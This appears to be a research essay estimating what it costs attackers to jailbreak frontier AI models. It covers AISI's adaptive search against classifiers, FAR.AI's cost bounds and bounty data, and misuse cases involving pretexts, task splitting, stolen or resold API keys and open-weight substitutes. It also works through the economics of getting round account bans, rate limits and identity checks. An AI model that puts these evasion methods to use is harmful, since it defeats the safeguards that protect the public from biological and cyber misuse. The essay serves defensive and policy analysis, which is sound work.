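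| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of queries | about $330 | about $210 |
| Number of queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost per query | 0.05 cents | 0.026 cents |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

*Results from AISI, with the cost per query calculated from its totals.*

The score measures how many specific technical details the replies gave to biological misuse questions that the search had not used. Basic extra prompting raised the average score against Anthropic's system from 25.5% to 68%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

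The bill covers the attack on the classifiers but not the simple jailbreak, written by a person, that AISI used to get past the model's own refusals. AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to find than attacks on the classifiers, so including that work would probably add little to the cost.

Labour costs far more than the queries. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. At an assumed $100 an hour, four weeks of full-time work costs $16,000, nearly 50 times the $330 spent on queries. In the cost equation, F is much larger than everything that depends on token prices. If inference became ten times cheaper, an attacker repeating this work would save about $300.

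AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The search triggers a very large number of flags, which would probably get an ordinary account banned long before the search finished. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added defences against this attack since AISI told them about it, so the $330 and $210 costs are for the systems as they stood in November 2025.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that they attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of the more capable Opus 4.5 because the same classifier system protected both and Sonnet was faster and cheaper. When a company uses the same classifiers to protect several models, an attacker can search for a way past them at the cheaper model's price, so the slow fall in flagship prices protects the flagship less. The attacker still has to overcome the flagship's own refusals,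 which may be stronger than the cheaper model's.

### Reconciling the two studies

AISI broke Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers for a few hundred dollars, while FAR.AI could not break either company's model and estimated that doing so would cost more than $14,200. The results can both be right because the two groups used different attacks.

FAR.AI used static attacks, whereas AISI used an adaptive search. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop improving. They left out adaptive methods because running a separate search for every combination and request would have cost too much.

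AISI also paid far less per query than FAR.AI. It made about 19 times as many queries as FAR.AI's bound allows for, yet paid far less in total. At FAR.AI's implied 41 cents each, AISI's 660,000 queries would have cost about $270,000. FAR.AI needed full replies from a reasoning model so that it could judge them, whereas AISI only needed to know whether the system blocked a message. Multiplying the number of attempts by the cost of a full reply can therefore give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of hundreds for some attacks.

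FAR.AI also tested newer systems than AISI did. AISI tested the defences around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025. FAR.AI tested those around Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on their classifiers for another eight months. Nobody has published the cost of running AISI's attack against the newer systems.

Cases where FAR.AI and AISI tested the same model provide better evidence. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

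OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after the system card came out and found no jailbreaks.

One would expect AISI to do better, because its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and the live verdicts of its classifiers, none of which an outside attacker can see. Before FAR.AI began its test, OpenAI had also fixed the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, though AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's result probably means that crude attacks no longer work, but that skilled people with good information can still get past the safeguards.

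### What developers spend on the same search

OpenAI searches for jailbreaks in its own models on a much larger scale than either group. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At the $1 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $700,000, roughly 50 times FAR.AI's bound.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and that figure fell to zero.

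OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, although they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company added defences against them. One part of those searches took an estimated 200,000 processor-hours, counting only those used by the target model. OpenAI's searchers could read the model's private reasoning, so outsiders would probably need more computing power to find the same jailbreaks.

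These results suggest that a large enough search still finds a weakness, even in a model that resists professional testers. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort, which is close to the idea of a work factor.

Some evidence suggests that the effort needed to break safeguards is rising. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the cost of an attempt stayed the same, a success would cost an attacker nearly five times as much. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use attacks that were generated to break its earlier models. It also covers only one set of attacks. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating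 system for jailbreaks, which would make results from different developers easier to compare.

### Hours of human effort

Hours of work are another way to measure the strength of a safeguard, and they capture the skilled labour that token prices leave out.

The largest published figure comes from a contest in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its classifiers. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats over seven days, according to Davies and colleagues. Four people got answers to all eight target questions, but only one of the jailbreaks was fully universal.

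At $100 an hour, the participants' 3,700 hours of labour would be worth $370,000. The top reward of $15,000 comes to about $4 for each of those hours. But the total doesn't show what a universal jailbreak would cost a skilled attacker, because it includes the time of many people of varying ability who repeated each other's failures. The person who succeeded spent only a small part of that time.

AISI measures the time its own experts need, which is closer to the cost for a skilled attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours in the second, which required a new attack. At $100 an hour, the cost rose from about $17 to more than $700. AISI expects a novice would need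 far longer.

The increase doesn't apply to every kind of request or every company. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The 2026 results for cyberattacks, six hours for GPT-5.5 and often a matter of hours for GPT-5.6, are about the same as the 2025 biology figure. This doesn't mean safeguards stopped improving, because the domains differ and the testers had unusually detailed access to GPT-5.6. AISI's experts also get better with practice and build better tools, so a safeguard can become much stronger while the time they need to break it stays the same. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team is working on better ones.

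Automation also makes expert hours harder to interpret. AISI's researchers spent months on their method, but a new search then needed hundreds of thousands of queries and very little human time. Those months of labour count towards the fixed cost F.

Bounties could in principle indicate what a jailbreak costs to find, since a researcher who can find one for less than the reward has a reason to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most other models and kinds of harm have no comparable reward. Developers may also dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is, and that uncertainty makes even a large bounty a poor guide to the cost of the work.

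## What abuse reports show about attackers and their budgets

The costs above come from researchers who set out to break a model. AI companies' reports on people they have caught misusing their models give some idea of what real attackers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools.

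Neither company describes a criminal group or a government running a large automated search for jailbreaks to get help with harmful tasks. Most of the attackers they caught used much simpler methods.

### How attackers got past safeguards

| Attacker | How they got help | Known cost or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Split the project into harmless-looking requests | Free accounts at 16 one-person organisations |
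| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | Not stated |
| User linked to Chinese local security services | Asked again after a refusal | Not stated |
| Dating-app company in China | Wrote instructions that looked like ordinary role-play | 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| UNC2814, a state-linked hacking group | Told the model to act as a security expert | Not stated |
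| Developers of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program | Used one fixed prompt with a harmless persona | Runs on a small Gemini model |
| Platform for virus researchers | Sent requests that Claude would refuse to another company's model | Dozens of users |
| Bird flu researcher | Used older and weaker Claude models | Thousands of messages over several weeks |

*Cases from Anthropic and Google Threat Intelligence Group.*

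Neither company reports what any of these attackers spent. Getting past the safeguards probably cost them little extra, because a pretext or a reworded request adds few queries.

A pretext is also easy to reuse. PROMPTSPY takes control of a victim's phone and prompts Gemini to choose the next tap, using the same persona in every request. This is a static attack, as defined earlier. Its developers needed to find effective wording only once, and every infected phone could then use it.

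An attacker who splits a project into pieces may not need a jailbreak. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. Each piece could pass for ordinary web development, which there is no reason to block. This method requires skill rather than many queries, because the attacker has to know how to divide the project and put the results back together. It suits a programmer better than a novice trying to make a weapon, because the novice cannot tell which pieces are missing.

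Two other attackers persisted after refusals, running a small adaptive search by hand. When Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, the user linked to Chinese security services tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for state control. The operator of an election-manipulation platform that targeted Malaysian voters responded to refusals by proposing milder wording.

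These methods worked mostly in areas with lighter protection. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The bird flu researcher could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that those models added little beyond clerical help and basic study design. The classifier let through two projects on redesigning toxins, but Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to block research on new compounds.

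In its cyber cases, Anthropic found no malicious use of Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger cyber safeguards. The attackers in these reports were mostly getting past weaker defences, so their success with cheap pretexts is compatible with the much higher costs that FAR.AI estimated for Fable 5.

### The closest case to an automated search

Anthropic describes one AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make the model reveal its private reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab then used those that worked in a larger operation.

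The lab wanted text for training its own model, as did others that used networks of fake accounts to copy Claude. It wasn't looking for help with weapons or hacking, so this isn't jailbreak search in the sense used here, but the economics are the same as for a universal jailbreak.

Such a search is cheap. If each request has 1,000 tokens of input and gets a 500-token answer, 12,000 requests cost about $170 at the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, which is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per request, the total is about $1,400. The lab's actual bill is unknown, and the lab may have paid less than the list price.

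Criminals and state-linked groups have built similar loops for other purposes. A Russian espionage group had AI agents repeatedly test its malware against security software and rewrite it until nothing detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran agents around the clock to find flaws in network equipment and write exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits.

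All three groups could probably have built an automated jailbreak search, but perhaps they didn't need one because the models already gave them enough help. This is an inference from what they did, and neither company has evidence of the groups' reasons.

There is less evidence about bought jailbreaks. The Security Affairs article *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* mentions that attackers were testing underground "jailbreak" services. Such a market would let one skilled person sell the same jailbreak to many buyers, each paying a fraction of the search cost. But without prices or evidence that the products work, we cannot tell whether buying a jailbreak is cheaper than searching for one.

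Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that, in early 2026, attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" for bypassing the core security of the most advanced models. Its examples of successful pretexts are consistent with this, because a pretext can get a model's help with one task without defeating its safeguards in general.

### What attackers could afford

Some of these attackers could easily pay for the searches researchers have priced. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. FAR.AI's $14,200 bound for Claude Fable 5 is less than 1% of the lower figure. Another criminal claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while also extorting them. Either bounty would cover AISI's $330 in queries against Anthropic's classifiers, but not the months of research that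 preceded those queries.

The number of queries is also within reach. The dating-app company exchanged 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, more than three times as many as AISI's 660,000. The company could do this because its messages looked harmless, whereas AISI's search would probably have got an ordinary account banned. For a well-funded attacker, detection is probably a greater obstacle than the price of tokens.

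Other attackers seem to have had much less money. The Iranian malware developer used free accounts, and someone in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news. A few hundred dollars may be an obstacle for people like these, but they are also the most likely to look for a free way around it.

### Stolen keys and hijacked servers

One way attackers can avoid paying for AI queries is LLMjacking, which means stealing access to another person's or company's model. They may find a model server that its owner left open to the internet, or steal an API key, the secret code that lets a program charge its queries to a customer's account.

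*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most of the senders were looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or probing for exposed configuration files. Many people or programs are therefore looking for free access, but the total doesn't show how often they find it.

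One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an AI hacking agent. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. If each step cost one cent, a full run would add $1,000 to the victim's bill.

The instructions also contained a jailbreak, which combined role-play with a false claim that stealing secrets was routine development work. A stolen key lets attackers query a model at the key owner's expense, but the model can still refuse, so these attackers also needed a jailbreak. Symantec's decoy had no working model, so Symantec could not tell whether the jailbreak worked. It is also unknown whether the group wrote the jailbreak, bought it or found it by automated search.

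Anthropic's cases show that stolen access can last for weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a program to find keys that companies had accidentally published, then rotated between them so the traffic blended in with the owners'. Criminals associated with the group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

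Thieves can also move quickly from one company to the next. The Russian-speaking group that demanded millions for stolen data tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several AI providers. It then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

How much an attacker saves on a jailbreak search depends on what they have stolen. In the earlier example, an attempt cost $0.00368 without the judge, including $0.00358 for the target's tokens. An attacker with a stolen key for the target pays only the remaining $0.00010, about 1/37 of the original cost. Several years of falling prices for the attacker model would save far less.

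A hijacked private server is less useful because it usually runs an open-weight model. That model can serve as the attacker model and the judge for free, but the server doesn't give access to a closed flagship. An attacker with both a hijacked server and a stolen flagship key would pay nothing for tokens, and would only have to do the work of stealing the access and developing the search.

A company that spends thousands of dollars a month on AI may not quickly notice an extra $330 on its bill from an attacker's search, but the provider would still see the flags that the search triggered. Anthropic notes that attackers also use stolen keys for cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. If the provider responds with a ban, it may cut off the victim while the attacker moves to another key.

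### Resold access

An attacker who doesn't want to steal access can buy it from a reseller, who collects accounts or keys and passes customers' requests through them. Anthropic describes networks that buy stolen keys from brokers and use each one until it stops working. Others pool ordinary accounts or exploit free trials.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found one Chinese-linked group trying to use a public program that opens premium accounts automatically and cancels them immediately. Another Chinese-linked group used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so several users can share them and split the cost.

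Neither Google nor Anthropic gives resellers' prices in its account of this trade. If a reseller sold access at half the list price, the attempt in the example would cost $0.00189 instead of $0.00368. The saving is almost half because target queries make up nearly all of the cost.

Resellers also replace banned accounts, so their customers don't have to open new ones. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for virus researchers, and the operator regained access within days. A reseller also spreads the account costs in the cost equation over many users, which lowers each customer's share. One relay that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

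Buying from a reseller has risks for the attacker too. One group advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic login details. An attacker who searched for jailbreaks through such a service would be testing the wrong model, and any they found might not work on Claude. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI labs, so a jailbreak could leak.

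These risks make the real discount smaller than the advertised one. For example, if half of all cheap resellers secretly used another model, an attacker would have to try two on average to reach the intended model, and would need some way to tell which model each reseller was using.

### Models with weaker safeguards or none

Theft and resale make a search cheaper. Switching to another model can make it unnecessary.

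The operator of the platform for virus researchers automated this. When Claude was likely to refuse a user's request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. The operator also wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

Zhipu, a Chinese AI company with money and expertise, made a similar choice when it tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable after the model's safeguards interfered. It then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because Zhipu's staff thought the safeguards on both were weaker.

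Users can run open-weight models without any provider watching. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on models stored locally. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, and the ban stopped further help from Claude but left the system working. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to write targeting software for electronic warfare had also connected that software to a privately hosted model.

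Anthropic doesn't say whether either user had removed the local model's refusals. Doing so would probably not have been difficult, since Panfilov and colleagues did it with only a little extra training.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned more broadly on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said that AI was lowering attackers' costs, largely because of the wide availability of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are programs that let AI agents carry out attacks, and many were originally made for security testing. The agency did not list automated jailbreak search among the causes.

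An open-weight model also limits what an attacker should be willing to pay for a jailbreak. A jailbreak of a flagship is worth at most the extra benefit that the flagship provides:

maximum worth spending = (value of the flagship's help − cost of running it) − (value of the open model's help − cost of running it)

Suppose a criminal expects to make $10,000 from a job with a jailbroken flagship model and $9,000 with an open-weight model, and both cost the same to run. The jailbreak is then worth at most $1,000 to the criminal. If a better open-weight model raises the $9,000 to $9,900, the limit falls to $100. If no open-weight model can do the job, the limit is $10,000 less the cost of running the flagship.

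Jailbreaks are therefore worth most for abilities that only the newest closed models have. Open-weight models trail by an estimated three to ten months, so a particular ability may not stay exclusive to closed models for long. But the closed models also keep gaining new abilities for attackers to unlock.

GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 per exploit to run in Epoch AI's test, so an attacker who wanted many exploits might save money by jailbreaking a closed model that did the work more efficiently.

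An attacker who switches to a substitute model may still be worse off. In the bird flu case, the researcher got thousands of replies from weaker models, but less useful scientific help than a stronger model could have given. A safeguard that drives someone to a weaker model reduces the harm that person can do, even if it doesn't stop them.

### How far the evidence reaches

The lack of documented automated jailbreak searches is only modest evidence that such searches are rare, because providers do not detect everything. Anthropic first learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from an outside research group, although the operation was using Claude every day. In one surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. The platform for virus researchers sent some of its traffic through a service that kept no record of conversations, which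 made them harder to investigate.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found an exploit and inferred from its code that criminals had almost certainly written it with AI, though the group did not believe they had used Gemini. It could not tell how the criminals had gotten the model to produce the exploit, or whether the model had any safeguards.

A provider has a good chance of noticing a search like AISI's, which triggers flags throughout. An attacker who develops a jailbreak on an open-weight model is harder to detect because they may send the hosted target only a few queries. If the jailbreak works, the classifiers don't flag the conversation, and later use of the jailbreak can look like normal traffic.

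If attackers run k separate searches, and a provider detects and publishes each with probability q, the chance that no search appears in a report is (1−q)^k. For ten searches, that chance is 0.1% if q is 50% and 35% if q is 10%. The lack of reported cases is therefore decent evidence against many noisy searches on hosted models, but weak evidence against quiet ones.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the cyber section of its September 2026 report describes only about half a dozen groups. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. A large automated jailbreak search would probably qualify, so its absence is more informative. But a company might keep such a case private while it fixed the weakness, or to avoid revealing that the method works. Attackers also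 use models from companies other than Anthropic and Google.

The finding about Fable and Mythos has more than one possible explanation. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers away, as they did with Zhipu. But Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos to the general public, and it released Fable 5 partway through the period, so attackers had less opportunity to misuse either. Anthropic might also have missed a successful attack.

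Some criminals and state-linked groups have gotten useful help from AI models by using pretexts, splitting up tasks and repeating requests, and some used stolen or resold access. It is reasonable to infer that attackers avoid automated search because these methods are cheaper, but the same evidence would fit attackers who lack the expertise, fear detection or use automated search without being noticed.

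The evidence is also slightly out of date. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, just before the increase the NCSC observed. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to teams of AI agents. Attackers who already use agents to test and rewrite malware would need less new expertise to automate a jailbreak search.

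## Rate limits, account bans and monitoring across accounts

An attacker who searches a hosted model for jailbreaks needs accounts as well as tokens. Providers limit how fast each account can send queries, and they ban accounts that keep triggering safeguards. In a long search, replacing banned accounts can cost far more than the tokens.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, call the total number of requests an attacker can make the query budget. Money limits it, and so do usage quotas, rate limits, monitoring and the attacker's ability to get around them. Their subject is distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, but the same limits apply to a jailbreak search. The attacker can send no more queries than the smallest of these three numbers:

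- money for tokens ÷ price per query
- accounts × queries allowed per minute × minutes available
- accounts × flags allowed before a ban ÷ share of queries that the classifier flags

AISI used 660,000 queries, costing about $330, against Anthropic's classifiers. A single account limited to 50 queries a minute could send them all in about nine days. But if the classifier flags half of the queries and the provider bans each account at its 20th flag, an account lasts only about 40 queries. The attacker would then run out of accounts long before money or time.

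### The cost of replacing accounts

Adding accounts to the attacker's bill gives

total cost = token cost + (flags ÷ flags allowed before a ban) × price of a new account

In the illustrative example, the search triggers 330,000 flags. At 20 flags per account, the attacker needs 16,500 accounts. If each costs $2, the accounts cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the tokens. Making inference ten times cheaper would lower the total cost by less than 1%.

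Only the query count and the token cost come from a real attack, and the result is very sensitive to the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16,500 | $33,000 |
| Classifier flags 10% of queries instead of 50% | 3,300 | $6,600 |
| Provider bans after 5 flags | 66,000 | $132,000 |
| Provider bans after 200 flags | 1,650 | $3,300 |
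| An account costs $0.26 | 16,500 | $4,290 |
| An account costs $4.93 | 16,500 | $81,345 |
| The search needs a tenth as many queries | 1,650 | $3,300 |
| Each ban also removes nine linked accounts | 165,000 | $330,000 |

If the classifier flags 10% of queries, the provider allows 200 flags before a ban, and each account costs 26 cents, the accounts cost $86 in total, less than the tokens. If each account costs $2 and the classifier flags half of the queries, accounts and tokens cost the same when a ban takes 2,000 flags. Providers don't publish their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

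The cost of accounts matters most when queries are cheap. In the original example, accounts add 5 cents to each query, which is 100 times the 0.05 cents that each of AISI's queries cost. FAR.AI's bound for the strongest models implied 41 cents per query, so an extra 5 cents would raise the cost by only about 12%.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can use in a minute or a day. Providers can set limits by spending tier, so that a new customer starts with a low limit and gets a higher one after paying several bills. An attacker who keeps replacing banned accounts stays in the lowest tier.

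A rate limit alone only slows a search. At 500 queries a minute, the 660,000 queries would take 22 hours, and at five a minute they would take three months. Ten accounts working in parallel would cut either time to a tenth, although an adaptive search gains less because some steps have to wait for earlier results.

Rate limits matter more when bans are slow. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 in the Chinese business press, reports that Anthropic has shut down some accounts less than two hours after they began trying to extract Claude's reasoning. At 50 queries a minute, an account that lasts two hours can send 6,000 queries. A jailbreak search would then need only 110 accounts, or $220 at the assumed price, instead of 16,500. Lowering the limit to five queries a minute would raise this to 1,100 accounts, or $2,200.

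Anthropic imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and it charges for the requests it blocks. A provider could do the same to accounts that repeatedly trigger its jailbreak classifiers, which would slow suspected attackers without cutting off customers flagged by mistake.

### Identity checks

Bans work only if the banned person can't easily come back. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that a customer must verify a phone number to create a first API key. Opening a ChatGPT account requires no phone number. OpenAI allows each number to be used for three verifications (*How many times can I use the same phone number*), so 16,500 accounts with API keys would need at least 5,500 numbers.

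Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers therefore don't have to prove their identity. An attacker whose account triggers a check can either find a convincing identity or abandon the account, and abandoning it is probably cheaper as long as new accounts are easy to get.

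Newer accounts can also have fewer privileges. On its recent models, Anthropic doesn't let API accounts created after 31 August 2026 edit the messages that precede Claude's reasoning, because attackers used such edits to extract the reasoning. A rule like this makes a new account less useful to an attacker, even if the account costs almost nothing.

The strictest identity check is to sell a model only to approved customers. Anthropic found no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But restricting access this way also keeps out most honest customers.

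### What fake accounts cost

Buying a phone verification is cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of sellers who receive verification codes for people opening fake accounts. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers need photo identification.

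The price also varies by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. The researchers give no price for an account with an AI company, so these figures cover only part of what an attacker needs. Opening an API account may also require a payment card, an internet address that doesn't look suspicious, and perhaps an identity document.

Purchased phone verifications sometimes fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. At 26 cents per attempt, a working verification would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

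Sellers have millions of verifications in stock for the US and UK, so buying 16,500 probably wouldn't exhaust the supply. The example's price of $2 is plausible for an account that has passed little more than a phone check, but it may be far too low for one that has passed an identity check.

Providers can influence account prices. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* reports a ten-month study in which researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined another 300,000 with Google's help. Criminals had been using free internet phone services to avoid paying for numbers, and the market price of an account had fallen by 30% to 40%. The fall lasted until Google began penalising verifications from those services. A phone check therefore gets weaker as people find cheaper numbers, unless the provider keeps updating it.

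Some accounts come with free credit, which can make them worth more than they cost. The security company Okta found a reseller that pooled accounts with bonuses such as $100 to spend on AI models through Amazon's cloud service, and charged customers 5% to 15% of the official token price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that Claude tokens are resold in China for as little as 10% of the usual price. Commsrisk's *AI Needs RA More than RA Needs AI* links this cheap access to the farms of SIM cards that supply phone verifications.

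A reseller charging 10% of the official price would supply the accounts and run AISI's queries for $33. But that price makes sense only for customers who don't get accounts banned. A reseller could earn about $10 from an account with $100 of free credit. If a jailbreak search got the account banned after 40 queries, the reseller would earn only a fifth of a cent from it. Over 16,500 accounts, the lost income would be about $165,000, so a reseller who noticed would have a strong reason to drop the customer or charge much more.

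### How many accounts a funded group can run

The distillation campaigns of 2026 are the best public evidence of how many accounts a well-funded group can control. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

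In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that it involved more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, nearly as many as in AISI's entire search. Anthropic's September report covered later campaigns.

| Campaign against Claude | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
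|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 55 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |

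*Accounts and exchanges from Anthropic and Lawfare. The last column is calculated from them.*

A group with this much money could get 16,500 accounts. At $2 each, even 25,000 accounts would cost $50,000, which is very little for a large technology company. The campaigns don't show that a small criminal group or a lone novice could do the same.

The accounts also lasted much longer than the 40 queries in the example. If accounts in a jailbreak search lasted as long as Zhipu's, 660,000 queries would take about 234 accounts, costing $468. They probably wouldn't last as long, because much of the distillation traffic consisted of coding and reasoning tasks that look harmless individually. Repeated queries about biological weapons give the provider a much clearer reason to act.

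Other companies have described similar campaigns in less detail. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Libon and colleagues add that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of sending queries through third parties to hide where they came from.

Google has not published a comparable count of accounts. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google DeepMind noticed unusual demand patterns and was banning suspicious accounts. The report relies on two unnamed people, and AIAIAI.FYI labels it a rumour.

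### Linking accounts to each other

An attacker can spread queries over many accounts to keep each one below the ban threshold. Providers respond by looking for signs that the accounts are linked. AISI recommends this monitoring as a defense against its own attack.

Providers can also use evidence other than the text of the queries to link accounts and identify who is behind them. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Metadata attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic attributed another campaign to MiniMax partly by comparing its timing with the company's public product plans. Anthropic also matched internet addresses and, in some cases, got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same people on their services.

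Anthropic now tries to trace a suspicious network to the organisation behind it before acting, instead of banning its accounts one by one. This can raise the attacker's costs because one mistake can expose many accounts. If each ban also removes nine linked accounts, the bill in the example rises from $33,000 to $330,000. If it removes 99, the bill rises to $3.3 million.

A large attacker can prepare for bans by keeping accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When unrelated customers share a network, the provider has more trouble identifying whose traffic it is seeing, but a ban on the network disrupts all of them.

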